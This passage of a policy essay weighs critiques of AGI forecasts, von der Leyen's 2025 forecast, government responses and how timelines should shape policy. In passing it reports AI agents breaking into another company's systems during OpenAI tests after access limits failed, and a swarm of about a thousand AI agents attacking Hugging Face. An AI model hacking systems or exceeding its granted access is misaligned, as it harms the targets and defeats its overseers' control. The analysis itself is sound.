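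State governments have made similar requests, but with conditions. In September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. In October eight states sued to stop the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. Claims Journal reports that after Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. If pauses like this lasted and spread to other companies, the AI Futures Project's condition that nobody deliberately slows development would no longer hold.

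No court had ruled on the nonprofits' case by 13 November. The companies could respond that their leaders exaggerated, but another group of critics has accused those leaders of exaggerating for years.

### Whether AGI is too ill-defined to forecast

Some critics doubt the predictions themselves. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 colleagues argue that the term "AGI" creates an illusion of consensus. Researchers who use the term seem to share a goal, but they define it differently, and some of their definitions can't be tested. A predicted date for AGI has no clear meaning if nobody can say what would count as AGI.

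Forecasters can reply that they have mostly stopped predicting "AGI" in this loose sense. LEAP and the AI Futures Project define their milestones clearly enough that a forecast can turn out to be wrong, though people can disagree about whether they chose the right milestones.

The events of 2026 gave both sides some support. Systems improved, but people still disagreed about what "AGI" meant. Some thought it had already arrived, while most forecasters still placed it in the future. Specific questions were easier to settle. Nobody disputed what 94% on FrontierMath meant, and the score showed that most panelists had been much too cautious. The objection that AGI is poorly defined therefore applies much more to headlines about AGI than to forecasts that define what they predict.

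The nonprofits' lawyers avoided part of the problem by comparing future systems with the best ones on the day of filing. This comparison is less vague than the term it replaces, but it is still unclear how to rank a new model that is better at mathematics but worse at following instructions.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are concerned more with who chooses the goals of research than with forecasting, so an accurate date for AGI would not resolve their objections. They argue that AGI became a goal partly through luck and incentives rather than merit, and that aiming for "generality" lets developers put off deciding what a system is for and whom it should serve. They would prefer more specific and varied goals, chosen by a wider range of people.

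### Whether the forecasts serve the companies

*Artificial Power*, a 2025 report from the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of the technology industry, criticizes what it calls the "AGI mythology". In it, Kate Brennan, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West call AGI "the argument to end all arguments". They argue that objections to a data center's water use or a company's market power seem petty if a machine that can cure cancer and fix the climate is only a few years away. The prediction, in their view, helps companies raise money, resist regulation and present themselves as the only people able to handle what is coming. In November 2025, scientists wrote to the European Commission with a similar complaint about its president's forecast.

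The companies do have a financial interest in these predictions. EconoTimes reported that in the week of the lawsuit, Anthropic set terms for a share offering worth up to $64.35 billion. Investors will presumably pay more for a company they expect to automate most work than for one that sells a good programming tool.

But a prediction that serves a company's interests can still be correct, and many people without such interests make similar predictions. Metaculus forecasters gain nothing from predicting an early date. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. AI Now could answer that outside forecasters still depend on what the companies choose to reveal. METR's study of Anthropic, which had most of its best evidence redacted, shows how serious that dependence can be.

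Company leaders' forecasts are better judged by their track record than by the leaders' motives. If self-interest were the main influence on the forecasts, the predicted dates should be much too early. In Todd's comparison they were only slightly too optimistic, which is modest evidence against the forecasts being mainly marketing.

AI Now's argument about power doesn't depend on the forecasts being false. A company that correctly predicts AGI in three years could still use the prediction to avoid paying for the harm it does in the meantime, and who will own AGI matters more if it is close. But the lawsuit shows that the industry can't control how people use its predictions, since the plaintiffs quote them as reasons to shut down its research.

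### Whether they distract from present harms

AI Now also argues that focusing on a future machine draws attention away from people whom AI already affects, such as workers under constant automated monitoring or families who lose benefits because of a faulty program. Politicians have limited time, so hearings about extinction leave less of it for issues such as housing algorithms.

The best reply to the claim that warnings about existential risk distract from AI's present harms is an experiment by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They showed different news headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential risk made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Whichever headlines they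 saw, readers were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

This is fairly good evidence about the public's concern, but it doesn't directly show how legislators use their time or foundations use their money, which are limited in a way that concern isn't.

In 2026, campaigners often raised AI's current harms and its future dangers together. Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online, joined a lawsuit about human extinction. The eight states that want to restrict self-improving models also accuse ChatGPT of coaching teenagers to harm themselves. Team Human's website warns that AI could be the last thing that ever happens to humanity, and also lists scams, deepfakes and artists' lost income.

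Hacking by AI agents is also hard to classify as either a present or a future harm, because it has already affected governments and companies and is an early version of the loss of control that the Statement's supporters fear. The distinction is still useful for other problems. For example, a ban on superintelligence would not help someone whom a biased program has just turned down for a flat.

### Whether adoption will be slow whatever AI can do

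Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the most detailed case against fast change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing new methods, building useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. Each step can only happen so fast, and there is good reason to move slowly where mistakes are dangerous. For example, a widely used hospital program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, even if its abilities improve quickly.

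The economic evidence so far supports their view. By late 2026, AI had had no large effect on GDP or employment, despite its rapid gains on hard tests. AI companies' fast-growing revenue is evidence against it. Two years is too short a time to distinguish a five-year lag from a 30-year one.

One of their narrower predictions, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, looks weaker. By 2026, AI systems matched or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. A narrow lead might not count as "meaningfully" outperforming them, but the prediction is closer to failing than they probably expected.

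The strongest objection is that some dangers don't depend on widespread adoption. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during internal tests. AI companies can also adopt their own systems immediately, and METR's study suggests that this is already speeding up Anthropic's research. Slow adoption elsewhere in the economy therefore wouldn't necessarily slow AI research.

Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this by distinguishing intelligence from power. They argue that a very capable system can do little harm if people limit its access and strengthen the defences around it. In the July incident, the access limits failed and OpenAI took days to notice, which counts against relying on such limits but doesn't show that better ones would fail too.

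In November 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote an essay with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, three members of the AI 2027 team, about where they agree. Both sides expected AI to saturate most existing benchmarks soon, so high scores in 2026 don't refute either side. They also agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future. They still disagree mainly about whether AI that automates AI research would quickly lead to strong AGI, or would run into the same obstacles as earlier technologies once it needed data, experience and permission from the rest of the world.

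## Ursula von der Leyen's AI forecast and the use of timelines by governments

Governments need AI timelines because they have to set budgets years in advance. On 20 May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, told a conference on the EU's finances that she expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026. That November, 73 scientists asked her to withdraw the claim.

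The forecast takes up two sentences of the *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025). She was arguing that the EU's seven-year budget is too rigid. It commits 90% of the money from the start, and its flexible parts are worth less than 4%. As an example of how quickly plans go out of date, she recalled that during negotiations on the current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

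### From "some expect" to "we expect"

Von der Leyen had been more cautious in earlier speeches. In *Remarks of President von der Leyen at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit* (2023), she said she did not know how soon machines would be able to reason, and that some people said five years. In her February 2025 *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* in Paris, she said that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year. In May she gave much the same date, but presented it as the Commission's own expectation.

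The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the documents behind the claim. The Commission took about three months to answer, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). It cited its staff's professional knowledge, the scientific literature and four people: the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker NVIDIA and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

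RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT* reports that at least one link in the Commission's answer came from ChatGPT, and that the ICCL complained to the European Ombudsman about accuracy and openness. The link also raises the possibility that an official gathered some of the sources after the request arrived, to justify a statement von der Leyen had already made.

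The scientists came from Europe, Britain and North America, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). In their letter, reproduced in peberanek's *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), they called the claim "unscientific and inaccurate" and said the Commission had relied on marketing by Amodei, Huang and Altman instead of "empirical evidence and formal proof". According to Combs's *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (2025), they also accused the Commission of weakening its own ability to regulate these executives' companies and of feeding a speculative bubble.

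A spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the next year. RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* quotes the spokesperson as saying only that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested" and that planners should prepare for different scenarios.

### Whether the claim was well founded

Von der Leyen's description of earlier expectations is fair if she meant AGI. Around 2020, Cotra's median for transformative AI was 2050, the latest AI Impacts survey gave 2061 for high-level machine intelligence, and Metaculus forecasters put AGI about 50 years away.

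If the second half also refers to AGI, it had little support from other forecasts. In early 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027. The AI Impacts survey gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by the same year. Even Kokotajlo had a median of 2028. Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027 was close to hers, but saying "we expect" based on one company's prediction leaves out nearly all the others.

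She may have meant something weaker, such as AI that does about as well as people on tests of reasoning. That would have been a reasonable forecast in May 2025, since a Google DeepMind system had already reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But the forecasts of 2050 were for AI that does most or all human work. If she did mean the weaker milestone, much of the apparent 24-year shift comes from the change of milestone.

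The scientists' letter also has weaknesses. It leaves out Bengio, who was on the Commission's list, runs none of these companies and has supported slowing AI down. His place on the list weakens the charge that the Commission listened only to people with a commercial interest, though one professor's opinion is much weaker evidence than a survey of 2,778 researchers. The scientists also demanded "formal proof", but nobody can prove when a future technology will arrive. Their request that the Commission seek impartial evidence was more sensible.

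The EU's research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, also made a poorly sourced claim about AI. In September 2025 she said that it could raise patent filings in materials science by almost 40%. Science|Business traced the figure to what seems to be a doctoral student's preprint that had been retracted four months earlier. A Commission spokesperson did not deny that this was the source.

### The claim and the AI of 2026

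AI did much better in 2026 than most careful forecasters had expected. By September it had scored 94% on FrontierMath and seemed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem. By then, the phrase "approach human reasoning" understated what AI could do in mathematics.

Mathematicians have warned against treating such results as a measure of general reasoning. *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (The Star, June 2026) reported on the Leiden Declaration, which objects that AI publicity can use particular mathematical tasks misleadingly in this way. The declaration came before the September results, but its objection still applies because those results are also about mathematics. METR's November tests also found models weak at tasks that call for judgment.

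Von der Leyen's forecast came true for mathematics and arguably for reasoning more broadly, but not for AGI as most forecasters define it. The spokesperson's more modest claim, that progress was faster than older forecasts had implied, was well supported in 2025 and looks even better supported now.

Von der Leyen was partly right, but that does not improve the evidence she relied on in May 2025, which was a handful of public statements. Superforecasters followed a careful procedure and still badly underestimated how well AI would do at the Mathematical Olympiad. One success or failure could easily be luck, so a government choosing whom to consult next time should look at many forecasts from each source.

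### What the forecast changed in Brussels

The forecast doesn't seem to have determined any part of the budget. Von der Leyen's case for flexibility also rested on the pandemic, the war in Ukraine, energy prices and floods, and it would have been nearly as strong without AI. In July 2025 the Commission proposed a €2 trillion budget for 2028 to 2034, which she called "more strategic, more flexible, more transparent" in her *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget*.

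Von der Leyen's argument for a flexible budget depended more on uncertainty than on a date. Right after the forecast, she said it was impossible to know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget period. That is a good reason to keep money in reserve, and it would have been just as good if she had said that experts' dates for AGI ranged from 2027 to beyond 2050. Someone who firmly expected AGI within a year would probably have asked for much more than a flexible budget.

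Kris Shrishak of the ICCL and the AI researcher Abeba Birhane think that such forecasts affect policy. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) quotes the AI investment plan in which the European Commission expects the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". The Commission published the plan, titled *Aktionsplan für den KI-Kontinent* (2025) in German, six weeks before the budget speech.

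Some of the costs Shrishak and Birhane list can't be the result of a forecast made in 2025. The Commission's contracts with Amazon and Microsoft, worth nearly €200 million, date from 2020 to 2024. Its own text-generating tool costs about €7 million over three years, which an office might spend on useful software without expecting AGI. Their best example is the EU's aim of tripling its data centre capacity in five to seven years. Data centres already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024. If officials chose that target because they expected AGI soon, a mistaken forecast could be expensive. But demand for ordinary AI could also justify new data centres, and Shrishak and Birhane don't show which of the two reasons led to the target.

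The Commission's later steps on AI safety are easier to trace to the EU's AI Act than to von der Leyen's forecast. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, before she gave any date of her own. The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that the Commission was paying for work on "loss of control" risks, in which people can no longer control an AI system. In July the Commission set up a team of 38 officials to deal with AI risks, according to McNeil (2026) in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*.

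### Washington and the United Nations

US Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read AI 2027. Asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. The same worry is one of the reasons the Americans carry on in the scenario's "race" ending. Vance also hoped that Pope Leo would provide moral leadership on AI. Three months earlier, at the Paris summit that von der Leyen also attended, he had warned against excessive regulation. The scenario may have made him more worried, but it didn't visibly change his policy.

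President Trump gave no timeline in his remarks in autumn 2026. The Associated Press reported in September that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". On 4 October, according to the *Washington Examiner*, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported.

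Four days before Trump announced the task force, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that there was about a 50% chance that AI companies would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). In support, he cited an attack by about a thousand AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He warned that automated research could produce swarms hundreds of times larger. There is no public evidence that his testimony led to the task force, and four days would be very little time to plan one.

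The testimony also shows how quickly a single forecast date can become outdated. Six weeks later, Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, wrote that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, so a senator who had planned around the end of 2028 would already have needed to revise the plan.

The new forecasts soon reached people who work on defence. On 19 November the magazine Defense One published *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), whose headline said that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year. The same day, Bloomberg reported, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that he opposed "any form of robust regulation". His position had hardly changed since before the forecasts came out. By early December no government seems to have announced a decision that it attributed to the forecasts.

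On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, to be completed within a year, according to Al Jazeera. He had supported an international AI watchdog since 2023, so the new forecasts can't be the source of the idea, but they may have influenced the deadline. If Lifland and colleagues are right, a framework finished on time in November 2027 might still come after AI had taken over AI research.

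The clearest government intervention of the year responded to AI that already existed. ICT Business' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus* reports that in June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced models. Officials could decide that a particular model was too dangerous to leave on sale without knowing when AGI would arrive.

### Sorting policies by how much they depend on a date

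In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments ask how to prepare for a range of possible futures rather than ask when AGI will arrive. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They choose scenarios that are plausible, serious and hard to cope with, and then look for gaps in their plans.

Some policies are worth having whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Sarma and colleagues list technical experts in government, the ability to test AI systems, and forums where countries can coordinate among these. Other policies depend on the timeline. Immediate, strict safety rules make sense only if AGI could be near, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it is further away. Officials who support a policy of this second kind should say which timeline it depends on and when it should be reviewed.

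They also recommend basing different policies on different evidence. Security measures should respond to what an AI system can do, even before its release, while labor policy can respond to observed job losses and wages. But an unemployment scheme requires laws, money and staff, which a government has to prepare years before the scheme is needed.

Sarma and colleagues want support for AI research to continue whatever the timeline, because research programmes and computing facilities take years to build. This is the most disputable part of their advice, because anyone who thinks that superintelligence would probably kill everyone will not agree that faster AI research is a good policy under every timeline. The recommendation also assumes that American leadership in AI is good, which can't be inferred from a timeline.

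They ask for concrete signs that would make a government reconsider its plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. But they warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has passed professional exams and saturated difficult benchmarks without any dramatic change in policy, partly because people disagreed about what each result meant.

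These two pieces of advice are compatible if a trigger starts a review without determining the response. Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is a company's version of such a trigger, and the argument over whether Anthropic has crossed it shows that even a numerical threshold can be hard to apply. A government also has to be able to measure what it is waiting for. In May 2026, METR considered its own measurements unreliable above 16 hours, far short of a project lasting several weeks, so a trigger based on such a project can't work until someone builds a longer test.

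### When officials who disagree should do the same thing

Suppose that preparing for AGI costs 1 unit and would avoid a loss of 20 if AGI arrives before the government is otherwise ready. Preparing pays if

probability × loss avoided > cost

so it pays whenever the probability is above 1/20, or 5%. An official who believes 10% expects to avoid a loss of 2 by spending 1. An official who believes 50% expects to avoid a loss of 10. They disagree by a factor of five, but both should prepare, and a better forecast would be useful only if it might take one of them below 5%.

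For more expensive or less effective policies, the same disagreement matters a great deal.

| Policy | Cost | Loss avoided | Pays above | Official at 10% | Official at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing, as above | 1 | 20 | 5% | yes | yes |
| Preparing, with hidden costs | 3 | 20 | 15% | no | yes |
| Preparing that removes a quarter of the loss | 1 | 5 | 20% | no | yes |
| A long halt to AI development | 12 | 20 | 60% | no | no |

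The numbers are invented, but Sarma and colleagues describe real harms that could belong in the second row. Rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply with them, make it harder to share models openly, and discourage research. Officials may overlook the lost research because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted, whereas everyone would notice a disaster that officials had failed to prepare for.

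The rule can also justify almost any precaution if the possible loss is large enough. With a loss of 20,000 instead of 20, it would justify preparing at a probability of 0.005%, along with many precautions against other remote disasters. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities reliably. The argument for preparing is much safer for AGI, because a wide range of forecasters give probabilities well above the threshold. Tadepalli, for example, thinks superintelligence is unlikely in 2027, but the rule would still justify the preparation in the first row unless he put the probability below 5%.

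The calculation also assumes there is time to prepare. Sarma and colleagues admit that if the heads of the leading AI companies are right about AGI, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time. They conclude that governments should start now with whatever they can finish quickly. If preparing takes three years and AGI is two years away, the preparations may prevent almost none of the loss, and a cruder measure that takes six months would be worth more.

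### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast of AGI can affect when AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about how fast the number of components on a chip was growing. It became what Moore called "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because the semiconductor industry based its plans on it and companies worked to keep up, expecting their competitors to do the same.

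A correctly calculated AGI forecast can turn out wrong because people react to it. Suppose AGI needs five more orders of magnitude of effective compute, which is growing by 0.5 orders a year, so a forecaster predicts that AGI will arrive in ten years. If the forecast excites investors, and their money raises growth to 0.625 orders a year, AGI arrives after eight years. If it instead alarms governments, and after four years they cut growth to 0.25 orders a year, the remaining three orders take another 12 years and AGI arrives after 16.

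More money doesn't always make a prediction come true. In the 1980s Japan's government began its Fifth Generation project, which spent about $400 million over ten years trying to build computers that could reason. Britain and the United States responded with similar programmes, but none of these programmes produced anything like human reasoning. Investment helps when a technology lacks money, but it may only pay for a longer search if researchers are missing an important idea.

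The bubble that worried the scientists who wrote to von der Leyen could speed up AI for a few years, because optimistic forecasts might bring in money. If the companies then disappointed their investors, funding might collapse, and AGI could arrive later than it would have with steadier support.

Warnings also don't reliably lead to restraint. Amodei has called for the industry to slow down, yet Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast as before (ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). Each company or country may fear that others will carry on if it stops. A forecast that AGI is close strengthens this fear, because falling behind by a year seems to matter more when only a few years are left. Forecasters who want people to slow down could therefore help to speed them up. Nobody can measure which effect is larger,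 because history can't be rerun without the forecasts.

### Forecasters who depend on the companies

Governments could avoid von der Leyen's problem by relying on independent forecasters, but these forecasters get much of their best evidence from the AI companies. The share of research code that AI writes, the number of experiments it runs and how often those experiments fail are probably among the best early signs of automated research. Only the companies have complete records of this data and can decide how much of it outsiders may publish, as Anthropic did with METR's study.

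Public benchmarks don't fully solve this. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. According to Sarma and colleagues, the mathematicians who contributed problems did not know this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick in a public ranking, but released a quite different version. Outside testers often get much lower scores than developers report.

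Forecasters can be too close to the companies even when no money changes hands. They often know the same people as the companies' staff and read the same research, so several forecasts that seem independent may share one mistake. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be separate from the companies whose future they predict, and spread across universities, governments and charities. (The language models that drafted their own review came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.)

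One proposal is for companies to agree on standard measures of how much AI research they have automated, in a form they could share securely with regulators. A single company has little reason to go first, since doing so might help its competitors or attract new rules. Governments could solve this by requiring every company to report the same figures at the same time. The reports would need to be frequent, because an annual one would be too slow if AI research speeds up in 2027.

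The EU now has a better source of advice than it had in May 2025. Its scientific panel on AI includes Bengio and Marius Hobbhahn, a critic of Cotra's model. The European Commission publishes the members' declarations of interest, so outsiders can check for ties to the companies. The panel will still need data that the companies would rather keep private. The Commission can get more of it than a think tank could because it can impose large fines under the AI Act.
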